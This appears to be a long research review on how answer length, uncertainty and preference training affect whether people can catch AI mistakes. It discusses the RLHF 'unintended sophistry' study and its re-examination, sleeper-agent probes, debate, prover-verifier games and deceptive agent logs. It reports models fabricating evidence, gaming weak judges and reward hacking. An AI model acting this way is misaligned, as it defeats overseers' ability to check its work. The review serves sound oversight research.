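
Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in four models. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the words it wrote. For the closed model, they measured how much several answers to the same question differed. Uncertainty rose with answer length in all four, and sharply at around three tokens.

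One proposed explanation for why uncertain models write longer answers is that uncertainty changes the first word. When a model is confident, the word that carries the information, such as a number, has by far the highest probability. When it is unsure, the probabilities are flatter, and it may instead start with a safe opening such as "It" or a phrase from the question. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. This explanation is based on inspecting examples, so it is plausible but not proven.

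In one example of the extra words, a model asked for the size of a dataset answered "It is very large" when the answer was 3,029. Another model, asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the answer was bunny costumes. The list includes the right answer, but a reader can't tell which of the three it is.

Length was a useful signal in practice. The researchers had a weaker model answer first and passed its verbose answers to a stronger one. Across several pairs of models and question sets, this gave better answers for the same money than choosing between the two models at random. A small Gemma model backed by Gemini 1.5 Pro could do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro alone.

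The comparison is between answers to different questions, so it doesn't show that shortening a verbose answer would make it more accurate. Hard questions probably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. The finding also depends on the task. On Stack Overflow questions, ChatGPT was verbose more often where it was more accurate. All 14 models in Zhang and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts told them to be brief, which most users don't do.

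### Longer explanations from newer models

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between length and correctness in newer models. For *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, they tested 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question once unaided and once with a report that another AI system had compiled from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, giving 5,746 responses in each condition.

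| | Correct responses (median tokens) | Wrong responses (median tokens) | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 280 | 256 | 0.04 |
| With the report | 660 | 668 | −0.004 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random correct response is longer than a random wrong one, minus the chance that it is shorter. With a value of 0.04, guessing that the longer of the two is correct would be right about 52% of the time. The report raised the average share of models that answered correctly from 74% to 81% and more than doubled the length of responses, but the remaining wrong answers were about as long as the correct ones.

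This doesn't rule out that individual models write more when unsure, because Farajiamiri and colleagues pooled all 34 models. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and writes 400 tokens when right and 500 when wrong. A weak model is right half the time and writes 100 tokens when right and 150 when wrong. Each writes more when it is wrong, yet if both answer 100 questions, the correct answers average 293 tokens and the wrong ones 208, because most of the correct answers come from the strong model, which writes longer answers. The real models' unaided accuracy also varied widely, from 37% to 88%, so pooling could have hidden a link between length and correctness in either direction. The researchers treated the length comparison as exploratory.

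The tasks also differ. Zhang and colleagues asked for a phrase, so extra words were a sign that something had gone wrong. In the radiology test, responses ran to hundreds of tokens, much of it presumably explanation, and an answer needs as much explanation when the model is confident as when it is unsure. For answers of this kind, length is not useful evidence of correctness or care.

### Which mistakes go unchecked

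If wrong answers do tend to be longer, a reviewer with limited time misses more of them, even if the reviewer knows about the pattern. Suppose a model gives 70 short answers, of which 20% are wrong, and 30 long ones, of which 40% are wrong. A short answer takes one minute to check and a long one takes four. In an hour, a reviewer would find on average 12 mistakes by checking short answers, but only six by checking long ones. A reviewer with 110 minutes would therefore catch the most mistakes by checking all the short answers and ten of the long ones. The 20 unchecked answers would contain about eight mistakes. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across all 100 answers, those 20 would contain about five.

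These numbers are invented, and the evidence for their premise comes from answers too short to overload a reader. Whether the premise holds for a ten-page report or a large change to a program is an open question. The arithmetic depends on the time needed to check an answer, which can rise much faster than its length.

In Zhang and colleagues' account, a model with no high-confidence next word picks a safe one and continues, without representing anything as a mistake to hide. Uncertainty alone could therefore make a model's wrong answers more padded than its right ones. To a reviewer, this would look like concealment, because the mistakes would be concentrated in the answers that are hardest to read.

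## Did preference training teach models to mislead evaluators? The 2024 experiment and its re-examination

A wrong answer can get past a reviewer because of a persuasive argument as well as extra text, and a model trained for approval gains from any mistake its evaluators miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes models better at getting wrong answers past human evaluators. The evaluators had a few minutes to judge each item, and they accepted far more mistakes from the model after training than before. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Three other researchers have since examined its code and found flaws that change what the main result means.

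### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish the true reward, the human reward and the training reward. The true reward is 1 if an output is correct and 0 if it is not. Determining it usually takes several experts with unlimited time, so it is too expensive to train on. The human reward is one person's judgment under time pressure. The training reward is a cheap automatic score, usually from a reward model that imitates people's judgments and so inherits their mistakes.

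A policy is reward hacking when it raises the training reward without raising the true reward. Developers can often spot this by reading a few samples, because the outputs look bad. A summarising model from 2017, for example, scored well on an automatic measure but wrote summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues were looking for a case developers would miss, in which human evaluators' ratings also rise but the true reward doesn't. These evaluators play no part in training the model, so their ratings can rise this way only if whatever exploited the training reward also misleads them.

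They named this unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry. "Unintended" refers to the developers' intent, so the reward, training data and prompts must be ordinary ones, not ones chosen to elicit misleading output. The researchers contrast it with intended sophistry, which someone plants in the model. One of their examples is the "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to write subtly insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

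### Long passages and hard programs

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four possible answers to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model, Meta's Llama-2-7B, had to pick one and argue for it. The team fine-tuned it on 531 examples and then trained it with PPO.

They did this twice, with different reward models. The task-specific one learned from judgements people made, with no time limit, of arguments about this kind of question. The general one learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena.

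For the second task, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. There weren't enough human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs in a pilot study. People wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or awkward inputs. The researchers therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise, counting a test as easy if many of the supervised model's programs passed it. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people and above the 0.49 between a person and the full set of tests.

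For the reading questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. For the programs, they hired 10 students, mainly of computer science or electronic engineering, with Python experience. They had started with 45 and 20 people, respectively, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who always accepted the model's arguments. Those who remained were therefore probably harder to fool than average.

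Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading question and could see the passage, the question and the model's argument. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts. They gave each verdict as a confidence level from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

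### More approval and more missed errors

The researchers sampled 250 questions per task and compared the supervised model with the preference-trained one. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The table shows how the human verdicts changed. The false positive rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question.

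| | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

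Approval and error together show which mistakes became more common. If correctness stays exactly the same, then, as shares of all outputs:

change in approval = extra wrong outputs approved − extra correct outputs rejected

change in error rate = extra wrong outputs approved + extra correct outputs rejected

For programs the two changes are 14.3 and 14.4 points, so practically all of the added error was wrong programs that evaluators approved. With the task-specific reward model they are 6.0 and 15.6, which works out at 10.8 points of extra wrong answers approved and 4.8 points of extra correct answers turned down. So on top of being easier to impress, the evaluators there had become worse at recognising a correct answer. (The sums are rough, because correctness did shift a little.)

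Evaluators also became more confident. On reading questions, more of them were certain that a wrong answer was right. On programs, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, probably because the students evaluating them knew that solutions to hard problems often have bugs.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators drove the result, and whether evaluators tried less hard on the trained model's output. They found that 71% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model in the first setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, though the third had only ten students and its result is barely significant (p = 0.049). On the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent 558 seconds on the trained model's output and 540 on the supervised model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. Both times are close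 to the ten-minute limit, so evaluators who needed much longer to check the trained model's programs would not have had the time.

The researchers also trained models on the true reward and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. These models became more correct, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, their arguments were generally unconvincing because training had not rewarded the model for its explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

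### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

Both models invented evidence. The supervised model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed. The preference-trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case, asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with a long quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

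It also used real evidence misleadingly. When asked what the Belphins in a science-fiction story are, it answered that they are an alien race, though they are robots, and quoted lines from the story that seemed to support this. Checking that the quotations appear in the story doesn't help much against this kind of mistake, because they do. The supervised model had picked the same wrong answer, but the evaluator rejected its quotation as irrelevant.

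The supervised model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, while the preference-trained model stuck with one answer. Its arguments still contained faulty causal reasoning, but the errors were subtler.

Evaluators reviewing programs often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads the next item in a list without checking that there is one, and the trained model made fewer of these. Its wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the supervised model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair, the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the official tests, and rejected the supervised model's, which passed 58.3%.

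The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a task into small named pieces, and a higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through a program). In the supervised model's code, an error might sit in a short function called "check", where a reader could find it. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead. Wen and colleagues think this led evaluators to rely less on reading the code and more on running tests, which the programs were good at passing.

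Easy tests could account for the increase in missed errors even if the tangled code had no effect. Suppose that 35 of every 100 programs are correct both before and after training, and that 19 of the 65 wrong ones pass the easy tests before training and 31 pass them afterwards. The 35% is close to the supervised model's real accuracy, but the other figures are invented. An evaluator who relies on easy tests would then have a false positive rate of 29% before training and 48% after, almost exactly what the study measured. To produce this increase, training on the two easiest tests would only have to improve 12 wrong programs in 100 enough to pass them.

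### A detector that found only the planted behaviour

Developers would like to detect when a preference-trained model is misleading people by examining its internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a method that Anthropic researchers had used on the sleeper agent. It starts with two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant says yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations for one text from its activations for the other gives a direction. The detector, called a probe, then scores any new output by where its activations fall along that direction.

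The usual measure of such a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. On the sleeper agent's flawed programs, the probe reached 99.3%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network and reported the best result from many settings, but on their own preference-trained model the probe still did hardly better than guessing.

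The failed probe is poor evidence that nothing inside the preference-trained model corresponds to misleading someone. The sleeper agent has two modes, one with the trigger and one without, and a probe can detect the difference. A policy that has only drifted towards programs that pass easy tests needs no second mode, which would fit information overload without intent to conceal. But the preference-trained model may represent misleading someone through different features from those that reveal a backdoor, and the probe would then miss them.

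Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the standard of evidence in research on deceptive AI, warn that even a successful probe can respond to surface cues such as villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary. To demonstrate this, they ran two published deception probes on entirely honest texts and counted the false alarms. They also note that when a probe averages over a whole response, the honest text around a short lie can cause it to be "washed out". If so, long answers would be the hardest to screen this way.

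Gupta and colleagues want the evidence matched to the claim, so that a finding about behaviour isn't mistaken for a finding about its cause. By that standard, the human study supports the conclusion that evaluators accepted more wrong outputs. It can't show what the model was trying to do, and the definition of unintended sophistry doesn't require evidence of intent.

### What the code contained

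Fluri, one of the supervisors of that position paper, had already helped re-examine the 2024 experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll explain that they first meant to build on the work by repeating it with AI feedback. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and got the original pattern, in which reward rose during training and accuracy fell. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the supervised model they released also favored one letter, answering B in 88.5% of cases.

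The explanation appears to be in the code, which during training cut each passage off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. For 86% to 88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that it was not.

This matters a great deal for the finding that correctness barely moved. If 12% of the questions are answerable and the policy can only guess at the rest, its expected accuracy tops out at around 12% + 44% = 56%. It started at about 52%. Training had hardly any room to make it more correct, so the main way left to earn more reward was to argue better. (A shortened passage might still offer a hint on some of the other questions, so 56% is not a strict limit.)

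The second flaw was that the reward model's input included the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The model could score an argument on how plausible it sounded but not on whether it was true, so the policy was not penalised for inventing a quotation. The passage was also missing from the task-specific reward model's input when it was trained on human judgements.

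Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper never mentions any of this, which is slightly unfair, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. But the paper doesn't say that the passages were cut, so readers would have to notice the omission themselves, and its abstract describes "a standard RLHF pipeline".

The three then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required switching from Llama 2, which can't take in such long texts, to Llama-3.1-8B. They had the policy reason before answering, whereas in the original experiment it answered first and then justified the answer. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to say that quotations marked as verified appeared in the story and that the model should not trust other quotations.

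With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. Training against people's general preferences had made the model much better at the task, the reverse of the 2024 result. Early in training with the new format, the policy sometimes argued for so long that it hit the output limit before giving an answer, and accuracy dipped until it learned to finish.

### How much the re-run settles

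Several things had changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran a control. They kept the newer model and the new prompts, but went back to the shortened passages and hid the passage from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the missing text had kept the model from learning the task. But reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return.

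In their summary, they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but this control doesn't support that. With the text still missing, a newer model or a better prompt removed the effect. They did not test which of the two was responsible, though they fairly point out that a result is fragile if it vanishes with either change.

Their definition is also narrower than the original worry. A model that guesses between two options can't get much less accurate. If its reward grows because it argues more persuasively while its accuracy stays at 50%, evaluators have as much reason for concern as before.

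Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups. The missing passage probably undermined the task-specific reward model just as badly, but nobody has retrained that model with the passage included. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, on an academic budget. More importantly, they did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to fool the reward model before it can fool people, so a policy that no longer fools the reward model should not fool people either. That is reasonable but untested. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be harder to catch when it is wrong.

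The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited every program to 384 tokens. The critics suspect that the limit rewarded dense code, since a program cut off before it is finished fails its tests. But in the version of the article posted on LessWrong in December 2025, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The easy-test reward would push the model in the same direction even if every problem description were intact.

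They also do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt whether the 2024 experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary preference training.

### The original researchers' reply

The LessWrong version also includes a response from the original team, who defend the flaws as part of the design. They describe the study as a "model organism", a model trained to have a fault so that researchers can examine it. They say they did not intend the fault to carry over to people, and that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that many ordinary rewards can be hacked, including those learned from human preferences, and that using one doesn't amount to eliciting misbehaviour on purpose.

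To defend the realism of their setup, they say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many developers can't afford long ones, though the leading companies may be able to. They hid the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long article against every answer.

The last point is the strongest. In three minutes, a person can read only a fraction of a passage of perhaps 3,800 words, and so is not much better placed to judge than a reward model that gets none of it. But this doesn't justify cutting the passage for the policy, which has nothing to do with how people evaluate. The earlier study the team was following also gave its judges help, including debates and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Without the passage or the tool, a judge has little to go on except how the argument sounds.

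The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to differ from studies that use "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", because a reward model that isn't given the text is brittle whether or not anyone intended it to be.

### Overloaded by the passage

None of this changes the human verdicts. A policy trained against a judge that couldn't check its work produced wrong answers that people given three minutes also failed to catch. When Chandna and colleagues gave the judge a way to check, the same kind of training made the model more accurate. The effect of preference training therefore depends a lot on which of these judges the people who supply the data resemble. Wen and colleagues point out that such feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on it.

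The reading task overloaded evaluators by requiring more processing than they had time for. At 250 words a minute, the passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read. The overload came from the passage, which was the same for both models, and it left evaluators dependent on the argument. Training changed how good the argument sounded, so even a short argument could mislead them.

The study compared the content and consistency of the trained model's arguments but not their word counts, so it is unclear whether the arguments were also longer. Wen and colleagues could use their existing data to check whether evaluators approved longer wrong arguments more often than shorter ones.

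For programs, the researchers measured helper functions and complexity but again did not report length, and the 384-token limit left little room for them to get longer. Going by the published measurements, each line took more effort to understand, which makes a program harder to check without making it longer. Limits on length would not have helped, and the 384-token limit may have made the problem worse.

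The researchers distinguish verbosity from misleading evaluators. In a table of earlier studies, they classify Singhal and colleagues' long-winded 2023 models as "Unintended but Non-misleading", reasoning that developers can usually tell from a few answers that such a model is doing badly. Yet the same paper lists verbosity among the reasons people approve flawed answers, and cites the programmers who missed errors in ChatGPT's replies. Singhal and colleagues never had people check the long answers for errors; they used simulated annotators, who only chose which answer they preferred. The table marks two other studies "not evaluated" for misleading, which would have been the better label for Singhal and colleagues' study too.

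### Length against a weaker judge

The 2024 dispute leaves open what happens when a judge can see everything it needs but is less capable than the model it judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI judges at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, saw each problem and solution in full and decided whether the final answer was right. On its own, it solved about 66% of such problems. The researchers withheld the correct answers from the judge and used them only to measure accuracy.

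The reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. So a policy can learn to fool a weaker judge even when the judge has all the information. The effect appeared in a far more capable model than the ones from 2024, though with no human evaluators.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, played by the same model, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both sides and voted eight times. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the debate closed about 45% of the gap.

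Their first attempts went badly, though. The critic was rewarded for winning, and with no limit on length, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The researchers attributed this to the judge's bias towards verbose text. They suspect that players normally learn to fool the judge in this kind of training unless developers restrict them.

An AI judge doesn't run short of time as a person does, so its failure here is length bias rather than overload. A person with ten minutes might tire and accept a long critique, or might lose patience and give it a lower score, and the experiment can't show which.

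To fix this, the researchers set a limit of up to 150 words per critique, with a penalty that grew as critiques went further over it. This stopped the critic from taking over. The limit also prevents fuller explanations in cases where a longer critique might have helped the judge, which the researchers consider a real drawback.

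## Solutions that became hard to check when only correctness was rewarded

In almost every experiment so far, the reward depended on what people approved of, or on an imitation of their judgement, so it is hard to tell whether a model's work becomes difficult to check only when training rewards approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded an OpenAI model only for correct answers to maths problems. People found its solutions harder to check after this training.

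### Longer solutions, then unreadable ones

The researchers used grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The model was from the GPT-4 family, with light fine-tuning on maths, including human-written derivations, but no extensive post-training, so it is unlikely to have started with a habit of pleasing raters. It wrote out a solution to each problem, ending with an answer. A program compared this answer with the known one, and PPO training rewarded the model when they matched. Apart from a small KL penalty, the reward did not depend on the working.

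Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that a model rewarded only for correctness reached about 80% accuracy. Its solutions grew longer during training because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training the solutions were largely unintelligible, though their answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

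A likely reason for the extra length is that a language model calculates as it writes, so a second attempt gives it another chance to get the answer right.

To measure legibility for OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 verdicts and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. The contractors could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions. With the trained model's solutions, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

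At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 190 words in 45 seconds. A solution that works through a problem three times could be longer than that and cause information overload even if every line were clear. The unintelligible solutions from late in training pose a different problem, since more time might not have helped. The experiment can't fully separate the two problems because length and wording changed together.

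A model's output can therefore become hard for readers to check even when training doesn't reward pleasing them. Methods that remove raters' length bias from a reward model would not have helped here, because there were no raters. Wen and colleagues' programs also became harder to read, but their training reward imitated evaluators' judgments, which played no part in the reward here. A reviewer can't infer from convoluted work that the model was trained to win approval, let alone that it is hiding something.

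### A small verifier and two provers

As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. The researchers wanted completeness, meaning that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even from a prover trained to fool it. Neither holds perfectly in practice, so they aimed for approximate versions.

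Training alternates between the verifier and the prover for several rounds. First, the verifier learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to score the correct ones higher. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as a reward model, but the known answers, rather than human preferences, determine which solution wins. Next, the prover trains on a separate set of problems, with instructions that assign it one of two roles. In both roles it should convince the verifier, but the "helpful" prover should do so with correct solutions and the "sneaky" prover with incorrect ones.

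The reward compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

V′ = verifier's score − average score

reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 3, 2, 1 and 0, for an average of 1.5. The first solution is correct and earns 1.5, while the second is wrong and earns −0.5. The last two earn −1 each, even if they are correct. The sneaky prover would earn −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1 for the same solutions. The helpful prover therefore earns less for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing than for a wrong one that it finds mildly convincing, which pushes the prover to write solutions that a weaker model can follow.

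Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its prover's role. This worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find errors.

After each round, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions go into the next verifier's training data, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and the mistakes became subtler. In one early solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna was nine, then claimed that five times nine is 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and concluded that the father was 75, an error that a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss.

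The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable. The researchers suspect that such a weak verifier can't check solutions at all. In one printed sample, the prover wrote sentences such as "Let us explain about some useful concepts" before concluding that Shawna's father had paid 385 dollars. One sample proves little, but we might expect such padding when the verifier can't follow the argument. Training with a verifier as large as the prover also failed, because it produced solutions that were accurate but hard to read.

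### How people did against each prover

Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. Nobody had trained it on human judgements of clarity, so training it to write solutions that a small model could check had also made them easier for people to check.

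People's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions instead fell over the rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have improved their later verdicts and fatigue would have worsened them, so the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

In the same pilot, the researchers tested a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. They retrained the verifier each round on new correct and incorrect solutions, and it became somewhat harder to fool. But over three rounds, people did not become measurably more accurate at judging the prover's solutions.

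### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says that the prover-verifier game kept half of the gain from training for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the model's accuracy was about 40% before training.

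Training for legibility may reduce accuracy less than this comparison suggests. The prover had to find the answer and explain it to a reader in the same text, but a second model could write the explanation instead. Kim and Lee tried this by first training a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, for correctness alone. A "translator" then rewrote its solutions for a small verifier and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator argued for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, but it used different models and a modified reward, so it isn't a fair measure of how much accuracy Kirchner and colleagues' method loses.

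Kim and Lee did not test human readers. The translator keeps the solver's answer whether it is right or wrong, so about 43% of its explanations argue for a wrong answer. The important question for a reviewer is whether people would catch these errors more easily than the solver's original mistakes, and accuracy figures don't measure this.

Their printed examples raise some doubt. In one problem, a library lends 42 books on the first day and three times as many on the second, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator's solution lists 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful version had become shorter and better organised, but a reader can tell which answer is correct only by doing the missing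 addition.

### Too little on the page

Kirchner and colleagues illustrated the legibility problem with a hypothetical superhuman AI whose code is so compact that nobody can follow it. By contrast, the model they trained only for correctness wrote more. Later studies have found models that leave out information a checker needs.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer, which is now a standard step in building models that reason before they answer. To test whether the written reasoning was enough to reach the answer, the researchers removed the answer from it and had GPT-4o-mini work out the answer from what remained, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two results agreed. The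 test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

Even so, sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On many tasks, cutting the reasoning short barely changed the model's answer, so the answer depended little on the written steps. Yu and colleagues also found that when reasoning grew longer during training, it tended to become more sufficient, so more text would have helped a checker on these tasks.

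Both of their remedies worked without lowering accuracy. On eight of the worst tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on worked explanations by a stronger model. Without these, the sufficiency score fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during training. With 64 examples it reached about 0.65, and accuracy rose as well. The other remedy added the sufficiency score to the reward:

reward = score for the final answer + α × sufficiency

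With α at 1, the reasoning became more sufficient and accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the model wasn't just copying the question into its reasoning, the researchers also scored the reasoning with any restatement of the question removed, and the gain in sufficiency remained.

Human examples can serve a similar purpose. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combined a reward for correct results with one for output that a second model can't distinguish from human work. On bug fixing, the trained model performed as well as models trained on correctness alone but made much smaller edits, which leave a reviewer less to read.

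### Harder problems and weaker readers

Grade-school maths is an easy test, because any contractor could solve the problems with enough time. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used harder problems from competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, gave two small models progressively longer portions of each, and measured how often these small models reached the right answer.

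The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems and wrote fairly concisely, but its reasoning ranked 11th of 12 for helping the small models. The three models whose reasoning helped most also wrote the longest. More accurate models tended to be less helpful, but the correlation was only −0.39, and Kimi K2 ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it.

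More helpful reasoning was also easier to check, at least in maths. When a small model judged a solution to be wrong, it was more often right if the solution came from one of the models whose reasoning had helped most. On the science questions, this link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. They think that checking such answers requires factual knowledge that a small model lacks and can't work out from the text. Training for clear steps may therefore help less when the reader doesn't know the subject.

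Standard reward models do little to correct this. When Roytburg and colleagues compared only problems that every model had solved, the scores from the three reward models they tested were almost unrelated to how much the reasoning helped a weaker model. A developer who adds such a reward model to training for correctness shouldn't expect it to make the reasoning easier to follow.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is more encouraging about checking difficult work. On open-ended frontier maths, models' judgments of whether a step was correct matched those of human experts more often than the models' own steps were correct. This is a low bar, because a checker that accepted every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as the steps were correct, and where most steps are wrong, one that rejected every step would do better. The models were also checking their own solutions, so the result doesn't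 show that a weaker model could check a stronger one's work.

Kirchner and colleagues' theory assumes a verifier that can become perfectly reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead models a person who reviews a finished model's answer and can wrongly accept or reject it. This is closer to the situation of a principal with limited time.

The small models in Roytburg and colleagues' study had no such limit. OpenReasoning-32B's reasoning, the second most helpful, averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, perhaps 4,300 words, which would take a person about 17 minutes to read. Gemma-3-12B's reasoning was the shortest, averaging 686 tokens, and would take about two minutes to read, but ranked seventh for helpfulness. A person might do better with the short version despite a few missing steps, or might be unable to fill the gaps. Roytburg and colleagues tested only AI readers,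 so we can't tell which from their results.

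## The cluttered log: a model of overload produced by seeking approval

Training for approval can produce long text even when the evaluators dislike reading it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small mathematical model of an agent that installs software. The long text appears because the evaluator can't see everything the agent did and doesn't fully trust the agent, even though nobody in the model has a length bias.

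### What the evaluator can see

The agent works in a user's terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. It has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation prints a message only if something goes wrong. The agent can add a "verbose" option, which also prints a long log when the installation succeeds, or it can skip NumPy.

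The evaluator sees only the log, which is the text these commands print. If the log confirms Python but doesn't mention NumPy, either NumPy installed without trouble or the agent never tried to install it.
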